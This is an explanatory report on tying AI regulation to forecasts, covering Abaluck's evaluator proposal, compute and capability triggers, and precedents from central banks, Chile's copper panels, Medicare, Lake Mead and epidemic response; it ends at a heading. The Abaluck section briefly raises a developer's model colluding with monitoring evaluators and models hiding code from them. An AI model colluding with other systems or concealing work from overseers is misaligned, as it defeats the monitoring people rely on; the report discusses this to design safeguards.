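# Tying AI regulation to forecasts from prediction markets and expert panels

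## What a forecast-triggered AI rule is and who has proposed one

A forecast trigger is a rule that imposes a legal duty when a forecast passes a set level. Applied to AI, it would put new obligations on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, once the estimated probability of some dangerous event rose high enough, even if no one had yet seen the danger. The obligation might be an outside audit, tighter security or a pause in development.

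The idea responds to a timing problem, which is that if regulators wait for proof of danger, the proof may be the disaster itself. The newsletter Transformer made this point during the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks whose critics wanted "evidence-based" policy. Nobody wants to collect the decisive evidence that AI can help an amateur build a bioweapon. If legislators start work only after a warning sign appears, the law may come two years later.

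A rule that applies at once may instead take effect too early. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the pause would last until Congress sets federal safety rules. If the feared systems are decades away or turn out to be manageable, the pause would burden developers and their customers needlessly. With a forecast trigger, the law is already in place but imposes fairly little burden until the forecast rises.

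### The parts of a trigger

Anyone drafting such a rule has to settle six things. The first is the event to forecast, for example a cyberattack within the next year in which the attackers use an AI system to cut off a city's water. The second is who the forecasters are, and the third is the aggregation method, which combines their separate probabilities into one. The fourth is the threshold, the probability at which the rule takes effect, and the fifth is the duty, which is what developers must then do. The sixth is a switch-off rule, which says when the duty ends, so that a single month of alarming forecasts can't bind an industry for years.

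The forecast can come from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 and sells for 7 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 7%. A trader who believes the probability is 12% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. The forecast can also come from an expert panel, a chosen group whose members each give a probability.

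The way a panel's forecasts are combined can determine whether a rule triggers. Suppose five panel members answer 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 40%. The median is 4% and the mean is 11.4%, so a rule with a 5% threshold would trigger if it used the mean but not if it used the median.

Calibration and the Brier score both help in judging forecasters. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier in a weather journal, and reports on AI forecasters such as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) still cite that paper. If a forecaster gives 80%, 30% and 10% to three events and only the first happens,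 the gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, their squares are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the average is about 0.047. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The Brier score barely penalizes forecasters for ignoring rare events, which is a problem for a rule about disasters. If a kind of event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2%, the right answer, will average 0.0196 over the long run. One who always says zero will average 0.0200, despite being useless as a source of warnings. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of skill with small probabilities, which a trigger would mostly depend on.

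### Compute thresholds and if-then commitments

The two triggers now common in AI policy are both observed triggers: the duty starts when something measured passes a set level.

Some AI rules apply to models above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state frontier AI laws in the US cover models above 10²⁶ operations and that a federal draft uses the same figure. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, also uses that figure and adds tests of company size. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

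Compute is easy to count, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But it is a crude measure of danger, because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. The bill requires the responsible official to consider such advances when reviewing the compute threshold. However, the review clause only allows the official to raise the threshold, which doesn't help if a small model turns out to be dangerous.

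The other observed trigger is a capability. Holden Karnofsky described "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In a footnote, he suggests that "substantial" could mean "greater than 10 percent" for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model can do this may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

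The probability in that example describes what the model can do for a person who tries. A forecast of the event itself also has to cover how many people will try and whether other defenses would stop them.

When Karnofsky wrote, these commitments were voluntary company policies, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published the most detailed ones. Since then they have moved toward law. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and specify the safeguards each tier needs. Working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues wrote its safety chapter. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Both documents let companies choose their own thresholds.

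If-then commitments have a political advantage that forecast triggers lack. As Karnofsky pointed out, someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are imminent and someone who thinks they will never come can sign the same commitment, since the second person expects it to require little more than some testing. A forecast trigger reopens their disagreement because it depends on the probability they dispute.

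### Abaluck's proposal

In June 2026, Yale economist Jason Abaluck proposed a detailed forecast trigger for AI in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. A government agency or its contractor would build AI forecasters, which Abaluck calls evaluators, on top of frontier models. The evaluators would have read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes.

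Each evaluator would independently estimate the probability of specific dangerous events within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the company continues its current and planned research. Abaluck's examples include a biological disaster following a model's release and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The results would appear on a dashboard, and a rule fixed in advance would reduce the risks to one headline number, possibly the highest of them.

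If the forecast probability of disaster crosses the threshold, the most natural duty in Abaluck's view is a pause on further frontier development while people carry out an extensive safety audit. Work resumes when the forecast probability of disaster, given resumption, has fallen for a fixed period. The condition "given resumption" matters because a pause itself lowers the chance of disaster, so a rule based on the unconditional probability might lift the pause as soon as it worked and then reimpose it. Under Abaluck's test, only a change in the company's plans, its safeguards or the evidence can lower the probability.

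Compute would still matter under the scheme, because developers above a compute or capability threshold would have to keep auditable records, give the evaluators access, and get authorization for any training run or release whose forecast risk is above a set level.

Abaluck's reasons are mostly about information and incentives. Companies do not bear all the harm of a catastrophe, so an outsider has to watch them and needs to know what is going on inside almost as it happens. Public prediction markets lack that access, and they need active trading in every contract to be accurate. Capability tests may measure the wrong thing, or detect a capability only after a dangerous change in something that nobody was measuring. AI forecasters can read everything and update constantly.

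Access on that scale creates its own risks. An evaluator built on one company's model could leak a rival's secrets, so the evaluators would run in secure environments with no outbound network connection, and only probabilities and sealed explanations would leave. A developer's model might also collude with an evaluator, so Abaluck would use evaluators of varied origin and keep developers from knowing which ones are in use. Companies that hide information would face penalties up to criminal liability. Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code from the evaluators on their own initiative.

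No one has yet shown that the evaluators would forecast well. AI forecasters are less accurate than superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, so Abaluck would add superforecasters' predictions until AI catches up. He would also test the evaluators first on events common enough to score, such as release dates and the benchmark results of unreleased models. Success on those tests would show that inside access helps, but it would be much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting a kind of disaster that has never happened.

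The largest gap is the threshold. Abaluck writes that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action and that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown, but leaves the level to separate analysis. A legislator would need a separate number for each of the four horizons, since a steady risk of 10% a year comes to only about 0.9% a month. The headline rule also matters, because five independent risks of 2% each give a chance of nearly 10% that at least one of them happens, while the highest of the five is still 2%.

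Abaluck also concedes that his forecasts can show that some action is needed without showing which one. To choose, one would want to know how each possible response would change the probability.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson described in the late 1990s, are meant to answer that last question. Traders bet on some measure of national welfare in two markets, one that counts only if the government adopts a policy and one that counts only if it does not. If the first market predicts the better result, the government adopts the policy. Hanson later proposed a form of government based on this idea, in which citizens vote on goals and markets determine how to pursue them. A forecast trigger is more modest, since it depends on a single probability and legislators choose the response in advance.

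In a 2004 article, and at greater length in his book *Predictocracy*, the law professor Michael Abramowicz brought prediction markets into administrative law by exploring how agencies could use them. One of his suggestions was a market to forecast the result of a cost-benefit analysis that would be carried out years later on a regulation under consideration today. The agency could then compare its own estimate with an outside one.

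Recent writing on AI mostly gives forecasts a smaller role. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that prediction markets might help a government price insurance premiums for frontier AI, though this still needs considerable work. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and incentives for companies that cross one to move resources away from the riskiest work. In that proposal, forecasting happens once, when somebody sets the threshold.

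### Whether any AI law uses a forecast trigger

As of early December 2026, no known AI law or bill has a forecast trigger. The closest is the EU code, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. Signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may state the estimate as a probability distribution and may draw on aggregate forecasts. An example framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, has a section for these timelines. Separately, a signatory must act before going ahead if a model's risks are unacceptable or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. A prediction can therefore trigger a duty under the code, but the company makes that prediction about its own model, and the duty doesn't depend on a numerical threshold.

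| Part of the trigger | Abaluck's proposal | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Specified disasters or dangerous developments | A model's risks becoming unacceptable |
| Forecasters | AI evaluators with inside access, plus superforecasters for now | The developer |
| Aggregation | A rule fixed in advance, possibly the highest risk | None required |
| Threshold | Left open | "Reasonably foreseeable", with no probability |
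| Duty | Pause and human audit | Add safeguards; withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary |
| Switch-off | Forecast risk given resumption falls for a fixed period | A new assessment finds the risks acceptable |

American bills rely on size and on official judgment. The FRONTIER Act defines adequate risk mitigation by weighing the probability and magnitude of a model's benefits and risks, and it defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Neither definition includes a number. The act would also require developers to explain how they use a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed their thresholds, which is effectively a forecast.

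The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on the website of Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors. Lieu's office says the bill would generally cover models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Neither bill seems close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

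### The case for and the case against

These texts are a good argument for forecast triggers. An official who decides that a risk is "impending", or a company that decides what is "reasonably foreseeable", is already forecasting, but without stating a number that anyone could check afterwards. A trigger would record the forecast and set the duty in advance, so nobody would have to write a law during an emergency.

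However, evidence that forecasts are accurate is thinnest at the probabilities that matter most. Among a hundred comparable cases, a 1% risk produces about one event and a 5% risk about five, so telling them apart takes a long record, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. Existing markets add little evidence. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* reports that roughly 90% of the trading volume on Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets, is sports betting. A company ordered to stop work could fairly ask why this forecast should outweigh its own, and nobody yet has an answer strong enough to justify a pause. An extra audit would do far less harm if the forecast were wrong, so weaker evidence could justify it.

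## Existing rules that act on forecasts: interest rates, budgets and water

AI law has no rules triggered by forecasts yet, but governments have acted on forecasts in other fields for decades. Central banks set interest rates using their own inflation forecasts. Chile's budget depends on what a panel of experts expects copper to cost over the next ten years. Water deliveries to Arizona and Nevada depend on how high a federal agency expects a reservoir to be on January 1. The rules differ most in how much choice officials have after the forecast is made.

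### Inflation-forecast targeting

Changes in interest rates take a year or more to fully affect prices, so a central bank that waited for inflation to appear would always act late. Since the early 1990s, several central banks have instead set rates based on forecasts. *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* (Woodford, 2007) describes inflation-forecast targeting, in which a central bank adjusts its interest rate until its own projection of inflation meets a stated test. In its simplest form, the Bank of England's test was that projected inflation eight quarters ahead should equal 2%.

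The economist Lars Svensson gave an early version of the logic, which Woodford (2013), in *Forward Guidance by Inflation-Targeting Central Banks*, sets out in a few lines. Suppose that inflation in year t depends on the interest rate two years earlier and on everything else that pushes prices up, written u:

π(t) = u(t) − γ · i(t−2)

Here γ is the strength of the interest rate's effect. To make its inflation forecast for two years' time equal the target π*, the bank sets

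i(t) = (forecast of u(t+2) − π*) / γ

With γ at 0.5, a target of 2% and forecast price pressure of 5%, the right interest rate is 6%. If the forecast pressure drops to 4.5%, the rate drops to 5%. Changes in the rate are proportional to changes in the forecast, so a small forecast error leads to a fairly small policy error. With a single-threshold trigger, a small forecast error can decide whether the whole duty applies. If the threshold is 5%, the duty applies in full at a forecast of 5.1% and not at all at 4.9%.

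No central bank just runs such a formula. Woodford (2007) points out in a companion paper, *Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, that the judgment goes into producing the projection, and that once it exists there should be little argument about whether it passes the test. The banks that work this way explain their projections in public several times a year, and Woodford thinks the procedure would restrain them very little if they didn't have to. The bank both makes the forecast and has to act on it, much like an AI developer that assesses its own models, although a developer has a commercial reason to skew the result.

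The forecast must also assume something about future policy, which caused problems for the Bank of England. Until August 2004, its projections assumed that the interest rate would not change. In February 2004, with the rate at 4%, the projection showed inflation reaching 2% after eight quarters and continuing to rise. As Woodford notes, anyone who believed that projection should have expected the Bank to raise rates within about a year, which contradicted the assumption of a constant rate. The Bank then switched to assuming the path of rates that financial markets expected, though it might not share their view either.

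A forecast of AI risk also has to assume either that regulators will step in or that they won't. Abaluck's "given resumption" condition settles this for lifting a pause, but it leaves open the deeper problem of policy that reacts to forecasts of its own effects. Bernanke and Woodford proved a theorem about this problem.

### The unemployment thresholds of 2012 and 2013

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England held interest rates near zero and wanted people to expect rates to stay there. The Fed first named a date, which by the fall of 2012 was mid-2015. In December 2012 it replaced the date with conditions, saying it expected to keep its rate between 0 and 0.25% at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, its own projection of inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations stayed stable (Federal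 Reserve, 2012). The inflation condition therefore depended on a forecast, whereas the unemployment condition used the measured rate.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*, supporters thought the numerical thresholds would help the public judge how economic surprises would change the date of the first rate increase. A few participants worried that people would mistake the thresholds for triggers that would force an immediate increase. The committee wanted to make clear that it would not follow them mechanically, and its statement said it would also consider other information. This kind of threshold, which only prompts officials to reconsider policy, is weaker than the threshold in a forecast trigger, which starts a legal duty.

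The Bank of England followed in August 2013 and made the same distinction between a threshold and a trigger. It intended to keep its main interest rate, Bank Rate, at 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains that the Bank chose unemployment because the figure is fairly steady, statisticians seldom revise it much, and most people understand it. These are good qualities in any number that a legal duty depends on.

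The promise came with three "knockouts", any of which would cancel it. One, based on an inflation forecast, would apply if the Bank's rate-setting committee thought it more likely than not that inflation would be 2.5% or higher 18 to 24 months ahead. Members averaged the probabilities for the quarters in that window. If they put the chance at 47% for the first quarter of 2015 and 55% for the second, the average would be 51% and the promise would end.

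The other two knockouts used evidence from outside the committee's own forecast. The promise would lapse if the public's medium-term inflation expectations were no longer anchored to the target, which the Bank would judge from surveys, market prices and other indicators as a check on its own projection. It would also lapse if a separate committee responsible for financial stability announced that low rates had become a serious threat that other regulators' tools couldn't contain.

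The Bank's 2.5% figure was a compromise. Inflation had averaged close to 3% for six years, so passing shocks might have repeatedly triggered a knockout set very near 2%. One set much higher might have persuaded people that the Bank no longer cared about its target. The horizon was a similar compromise. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) record an eight-to-one vote in which Martin Weale supported the general idea but dissented because he wanted a shorter horizon. Individual members could decide that a knockout had been triggered even if the committee as a whole disagreed.

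Unemployment then fell far faster than the Bank expected. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) judged that unemployment was as likely to reach 7% after the third quarter of 2016, the end of its forecast period, as before it. By November the Bank saw a two-in-five chance of unemployment reaching 7% by the last quarter of 2014, as City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported. Outside forecasters in a Reuters survey, cited in the minutes of the Bank's January meeting (Bank of England, 2014), had brought forward their expected date, but only to February 2015. Unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014, six months after the Bank had made its promise.

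The Bank had warned in August that the path of unemployment depended on productivity, about which its members disagreed. If each worker produced more as the economy recovered, firms could meet demand without much hiring. By the time of the Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), productivity had barely improved and employers had taken on almost half a million more people since August. One miss doesn't prove that the Bank's probabilities were badly calibrated. But if a law had imposed a duty when unemployment reached 7%, the duty would have begun about two and a half years before companies would reasonably have planned for it.

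Reaching the 7% threshold only required the Bank to reconsider its policy, so the forecasting error did not force it to raise rates. The Bank judged that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of GDP, and inflation had fallen back to 2%. It put the chance of inflation at or above 2.5% at around one third, so the forecast knockout was not close to being triggered either. The Bank left Bank Rate at 0.5% and issued new guidance with no unemployment threshold, which took effect once the old promise ceased to apply. Bank Rate did not go above 0.5% until August 2018.

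The Fed's threshold ended in much the same way. When Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, introduced it, he said that under the Fed's forecast it implied a first rate increase in 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*. By March 2014 unemployment was already 6.7%. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014), from that month, Janet Yellen said that the job market had recovered faster than the Fed expected and that inflation had been lower. The threshold covered what the Fed would do while unemployment was above 6.5%, but people now wanted to know what it would do below that level.

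The Federal Reserve (2014) therefore replaced the 6.5% threshold with a general description of what it would consider, and said its intentions had not changed. One member, Narayana Kocherlakota, objected that the new wording weakened the Fed's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2%. Unemployment fell below 6.5% the next month, and the Fed first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%. The original guess of 2015 was right even though the unemployment forecast behind it was wrong. An automatic increase at 6.5% would have come more than a year and a half before the actual one.

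Both banks kept their promise to leave rates alone until the threshold was reached, but neither was obliged to change them after that. An AI law could similarly require a regulator only to hold a review when a forecast passes a set level. That would limit the damage from a bad forecast, but it would also allow a regulator who preferred not to act to keep doing nothing. A deadline and a duty to publish reasons would make that harder.

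### Chile's copper and growth panels

Chile's government gets much of its money from copper, and the price of copper swings widely. To avoid spending booms and sudden cuts, the government plans its budget around the revenue it would collect if the economy were on its trend path and copper sold at its long-run price. Two panels of outside experts estimate trend growth and the long-run copper price. Dipres, the budget office, uses these estimates to work out how much the government can spend while meeting its fiscal target.

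If copper sells for more than the panel's price, the government is supposed to treat the difference as temporary. If it sells for less, the government can keep spending as though the price had held. The panel's price for the 2027 budget is $5.37 a pound. The *Informe de Tendencias del Mercado del Cobre* (2026) from Cochilco, the state copper commission, projects an average of $5.10 for that year. If the commission is right, the budget will count on revenue from a copper price 27 cents a pound higher than the actual one.

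The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Comentarios y recomendaciones sobre el funcionamiento de los Comités Consultivos* (2019) describes how people are appointed to the panels. The council, an independent body that monitors the public finances, observes the process and checks the calculations. Under the 2019 rules, experts sign up on a public register and the budget office checks whether they are eligible. The council suggests names for vacant seats, and the finance minister makes the appointments. Members can serve for up to six years in a row, but the minister can replace them earlier if reasons are given.

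In practice, there were few candidates to choose from. In 2019 the copper register held 22 people, of whom 16 were eligible and 14 sat on the panel, two more than the minimum. The council urged the ministry to advertise at universities, banks and research centers, including foreign ones. A panel on AI disasters would probably have a similar shortage, made worse because many qualified people work for the companies the rule would bind.

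The copper panel had grown to 24 members by 2026, and Dipres' *Acta Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026) describes how they worked. They met in July and had about a month to submit a price for each year from 2027 to 2036, in 2027 money, with their reasons. They answered as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Their methods varied widely. One member fitted a regression to stocks, production, consumption and the exchange rate, another used the prices that mining companies assume in their project studies, and a third built a statistical model of copper futures.

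Dipres, the budget office, averaged each member's ten yearly price forecasts, dropped the highest and lowest of the 24 averages, averaged the rest and rounded to the nearest cent. The two dropped averages were 631 and 415 US cents, and the final figure was 537. Dipres published every member's yearly forecasts and reasoning, but in an order that doesn't match the list of names, so readers can inspect each forecast without knowing who made it.

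The choice of method made little difference here, since the plain average of all 24 figures is 536 cents and the median is 532. Dropping the extremes also limits one person's influence on the result. If the lowest forecaster had instead named an absurdly high price, the result would have risen by only about 8 cents, to 545. These differences are small because the highest copper forecast was only about one and a half times the lowest. The choice of method would matter much more with forecasts as far apart as those of the five-member panel described earlier.

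The panels' accuracy is harder to judge, partly because nobody can fully score a forecast for 2027 to 2036 until the period is over. Chile's decision to have independent panels make the key estimates, instead of politicians, is easier to defend. In *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that official budget and growth forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, and more so the further ahead they looked.

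Independent experts can still be swayed by the market. The panel's copper price for the 2025 budget was 409 cents, according to Dipres' *Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2024* (2024). Two years later it was 31% higher, although the ten-year periods covered by the two estimates share eight years. All but one of the 2026 forecasts were above the highest forecast of 2024. Inflation explains a little of the increase, since each panel used the money of its own budget year, but most of it came from experts expecting higher long-run prices.

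If the copper price falls back, the rule will have allowed spending it was meant to prevent. To limit this risk, an advisory committee led by Vittorio Corbo, a former central bank governor, recommended that the budget adjust only partly when the long-run price shifts sharply, according to Libertad y Desarrollo, a Chilean think tank. An AI rule could similarly act on an average of several months' forecasts, but it would then react more slowly to a real change.

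Officials have also interfered with the process. On August 9, 2021, three days after the panels' first meetings, the finance ministry published a new method for calculating the two estimates. A decree restoring the old method appeared on September 14, the day after the panels' results came out, and took effect retroactively from August 6. In its *Análisis y recomendaciones sobre el funcionamiento de los Comités Consultivos* (2021), the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo complained of the uncertainty this had caused and noted that the ministry had not asked it to suggest any panel members that year. The council nevertheless found that the final calculations followed the rules.

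Another worry was that official advice might sway the experts. On the council's recommendation, the Ministerio de Hacienda stopped letting the copper panel consult the state copper commission. Despite these problems, the government still uses the panels' numbers, but it sets its own fiscal target and can miss it.

### Medicare's spending triggers

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people, has had two triggers that depended on official spending projections. Congress created the first in the Medicare Modernization Act of 2003. Each year the program's trustees project what share of Medicare's spending will come from general tax revenue rather than payroll taxes, premiums and other dedicated income. If they project in two consecutive reports that this share will pass 45% within seven years, they must issue a funding warning. The president then has 15 days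 after the next budget to send Congress a bill in response, and Congress is supposed to consider it under a fast procedure.

The trustees issued their first warning in 2007, and President Bush sent Congress a bill in February 2008. That July the House voted to suspend the fast procedure, and the bill never became law. The trustees kept issuing warnings through 2013, but President Obama sent no bills in response. The warnings resumed in 2018. The forecasts triggered the warnings as intended, but the law only required politicians to propose and debate a response, and Congress could vote to skip the debate.

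The Affordable Care Act of 2010 tried a much stronger design. Medicare's chief actuary would compare a target with the growth in spending per person over a five-year period that was partly in the future. If growth exceeded the target, a 15-member Independent Payment Advisory Board had to propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress passed its own. If the board proposed nothing, the secretary of health had to propose savings instead.

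This trigger never fired. Medicare spending grew slowly, and the actuary found every year from 2013 to 2017 that growth was within the target. In 2016 the trustees expected growth to exceed the target for the first time in 2017, but a year later they moved that date to 2021. No president nominated anyone to the board, and Congress abolished it in February 2018.

A law that Congress can ignore and one that it repeals before its first use don't say much about forecasting. They do suggest that a forecast trigger needs support from the people who could switch it off. The board's opponents had eight years in which to attack its powers, during which it hadn't saved any money that supporters could point to. An AI trigger that stayed quiet for years would be open to the same attack. (The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law of 1985, whose automatic cuts also depended on official forecasts, met its trouble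 in court.)

### Water shortages at Lake Mead

The Colorado River rule comes closest to a working forecast trigger. Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, supplies Arizona, California, Nevada and Mexico. Each August the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, publishes a projection of the lake's level on the following January 1. Under guidelines that the US Department of the Interior adopted in 2007, if the projection is at or below 1,075 feet above sea level, Arizona and Nevada together lose 333,000 acre-feet of water for the coming year (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). The cut grows to 417,000 acre-feet below 1,050 feet and to 500,000 below 1,025. A 2019 agreement added further water contributions, some of which start at higher lake levels.

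The Bureau first declared a shortage under the rule in August 2021, when it projected that the lake would stand at 1,065.85 feet at the start of 2022. The cuts took effect, and the lake ended 2021 within about a foot of the projection. Accuracy is easier here than in most forecasting, because the spring snowmelt has reached the reservoirs by August and the Bureau largely controls the January level through the releases it plans.

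Projections beyond the next winter are much less accurate. For years they relied on river flows from 1981 to 2010, which included the wet 1980s, so they tended to be too high as the region dried. They can also be too low. In August 2022 the Bureau declared a deeper shortage for 2023, but a very snowy winter followed and the lake rose by more than 20 feet in 2023. The shortage for 2024 returned to the first level. Because the rule uses projections less than five months ahead and is applied afresh every August, neither kind of error could affect its decisions for long.

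Even here, officials adjusted the number. In May 2022 the Bureau held back 480,000 acre-feet of water upstream in Lake Powell to protect the dam there. When it calculated that year's shortage, it counted the water as if it had gone down to Lake Mead, so that the emergency measure wouldn't deepen the cuts. That was a sensible way to treat the states, but it meant the figure in the rule was no longer a plain forecast of Lake Mead's level. Anyone writing an AI trigger should expect requests for similar adjustments and decide beforehand who may grant them.

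The 2007 guidelines run to the end of 2026. In January 2026 the Bureau published a draft environmental review that compared several possible replacements without choosing one. Some would rely more on what has already happened. One of these would set the releases from Lake Powell by the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. This would give less warning than a forecast, but the number would be harder to dispute.

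One advantage of the Lake Mead rule was that the states helped negotiate the cuts before anyone knew exactly when they would come. Another was that it relied on a forecast of the lake's level that anyone could check in January, whereas no forecast of an AI disaster can be checked as regularly.

| Rule | Who forecasts | Who is bound | How automatic | How it failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation-forecast targeting | The central bank | The same bank | Numerical test, but judgment goes into the forecast | Held; the Bank of England had to change what its forecasts assumed about interest rates |
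| Fed and Bank of England thresholds, 2012–14 | Each bank, for the inflation condition | The same bank | Low: a level for reconsidering | Unemployment fell much faster than forecast; both banks replaced the threshold and left rates alone |
| Chile's budget rule | Two panels of outside experts | The government, when it plans spending | High for the calculation; the government sets the target | Held, despite a change of method in mid-process in 2021; the copper price rose 31% in two years |
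| Medicare 45% warning | The program's trustees | The president and Congress | Automatic warning, with no automatic savings | Fired repeatedly; Congress set its own procedure aside |
| Medicare payment board | Medicare's chief actuary | The board or the health secretary | High: savings take effect unless Congress replaces them | Never fired; Congress repealed it in 2018 |
| Lake Mead shortages | The Bureau of Reclamation | Arizona and Nevada, and others under later agreements | High: fixed cuts at fixed levels | Held from the first shortage in 2021, with an adjustment to the count in 2022 |

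## Triggers in epidemic response

Officials have much less time to respond to an epidemic than to a falling reservoir, and the early evidence is often a handful of cases. Health authorities have therefore tried several ways of deciding in advance when to act. Some wait for a committee of experts to declare an emergency. Others act when the number of cases or deaths passes a set level, and a few base the decision on a model's forecast.

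### Expert declarations in 1976 and 2009

In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with flu and one died. The public health scholar Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios that the cause was a swine flu virus of the type then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, head of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole country and gave the government two weeks to decide. President Ford agreed. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a history commissioned by the health secretary, reports that more than 40 million Americans got the vaccine but the disease never reappeared. The government suspended the program in December, after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyzes people and sometimes kills them.

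Sencer's memo called a pandemic a "strong possibility" but gave no probability. In *Reflections*, the book's chapter of lessons, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that this left Ford stuck, because nobody had stated a probability that could be lowered when the summer passed quietly. Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's outside advisers, had asked what evidence would make officials change course, and what they would do instead. The advisory committee never answered. Some of the scientists did estimate the chance of an epidemic, but only as a favor to a colleague who was writing a paper, and they resented having to do it.

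The two-week deadline also covered a decision that could have waited. Manufacturers had to order eggs quickly to make any vaccine, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it. Neustadt and Fineberg would have started production at once and made mass vaccination wait for an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Since no second outbreak came, the government would have paid for a vaccine it didn't use and avoided most of the harm. Leading skeptics of the program told them that if the virus had returned, planning and vaccination could have been done within two months, though that may be optimistic. An AI law could similarly require companies to prepare for a pause while the forecast is still uncertain, but require the pause itself only on stronger evidence.

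On June 11, 2009, Margaret Chan, director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared a pandemic of H1N1 swine flu on the advice of an emergency committee. This raised the WHO's alert level to phase 6, the highest, and several governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at that phase. Phase 6 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and in another country elsewhere. The criteria did not include severity, and most people who caught the virus had a mild illness. Inside Story reports a complaint by two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, that the WHO had dropped severity from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared. Britain's contract with GlaxoSmithKline had no break clause, so ministers had to negotiate to cancel doses they no longer wanted.

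A year later, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) reported that key scientists who advised the WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the advice. The WHO had never publicly disclosed this. It had also kept the names of the emergency committee's members secret. The committee's chair said this was partly to prevent lobbying, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). Chan denied that industry profits had influenced any decision.

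Fineberg led the official review, which was already under way when the article appeared. The final report, the WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found no malfeasance. But according to the Associated Press (2011), the reviewers' draft called the phases "needlessly complex", objected to keeping the advisers' identities secret and found that the WHO had managed potential conflicts of interest poorly. Secrecy had protected the advisers from lobbying, but it also prevented outsiders from checking their interests. Chile avoids part of this problem by naming its panel members but not disclosing who gave which forecast.

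The WHO later separated its global phases from countries' own decisions, which weakened the automatic link that had caused the trouble. Recent reforms partly restore it. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, which took effect for most countries in September 2025, created a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency". A disease can qualify if it is "at high risk" of spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious disruption, so the director-general may now act on a forecast. The amendments set no probability for "high risk". Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would have to make vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO after such a declaration, with a target of 20% of their current production. The agreement left the details to a further annex.

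### Germany's emergency brake

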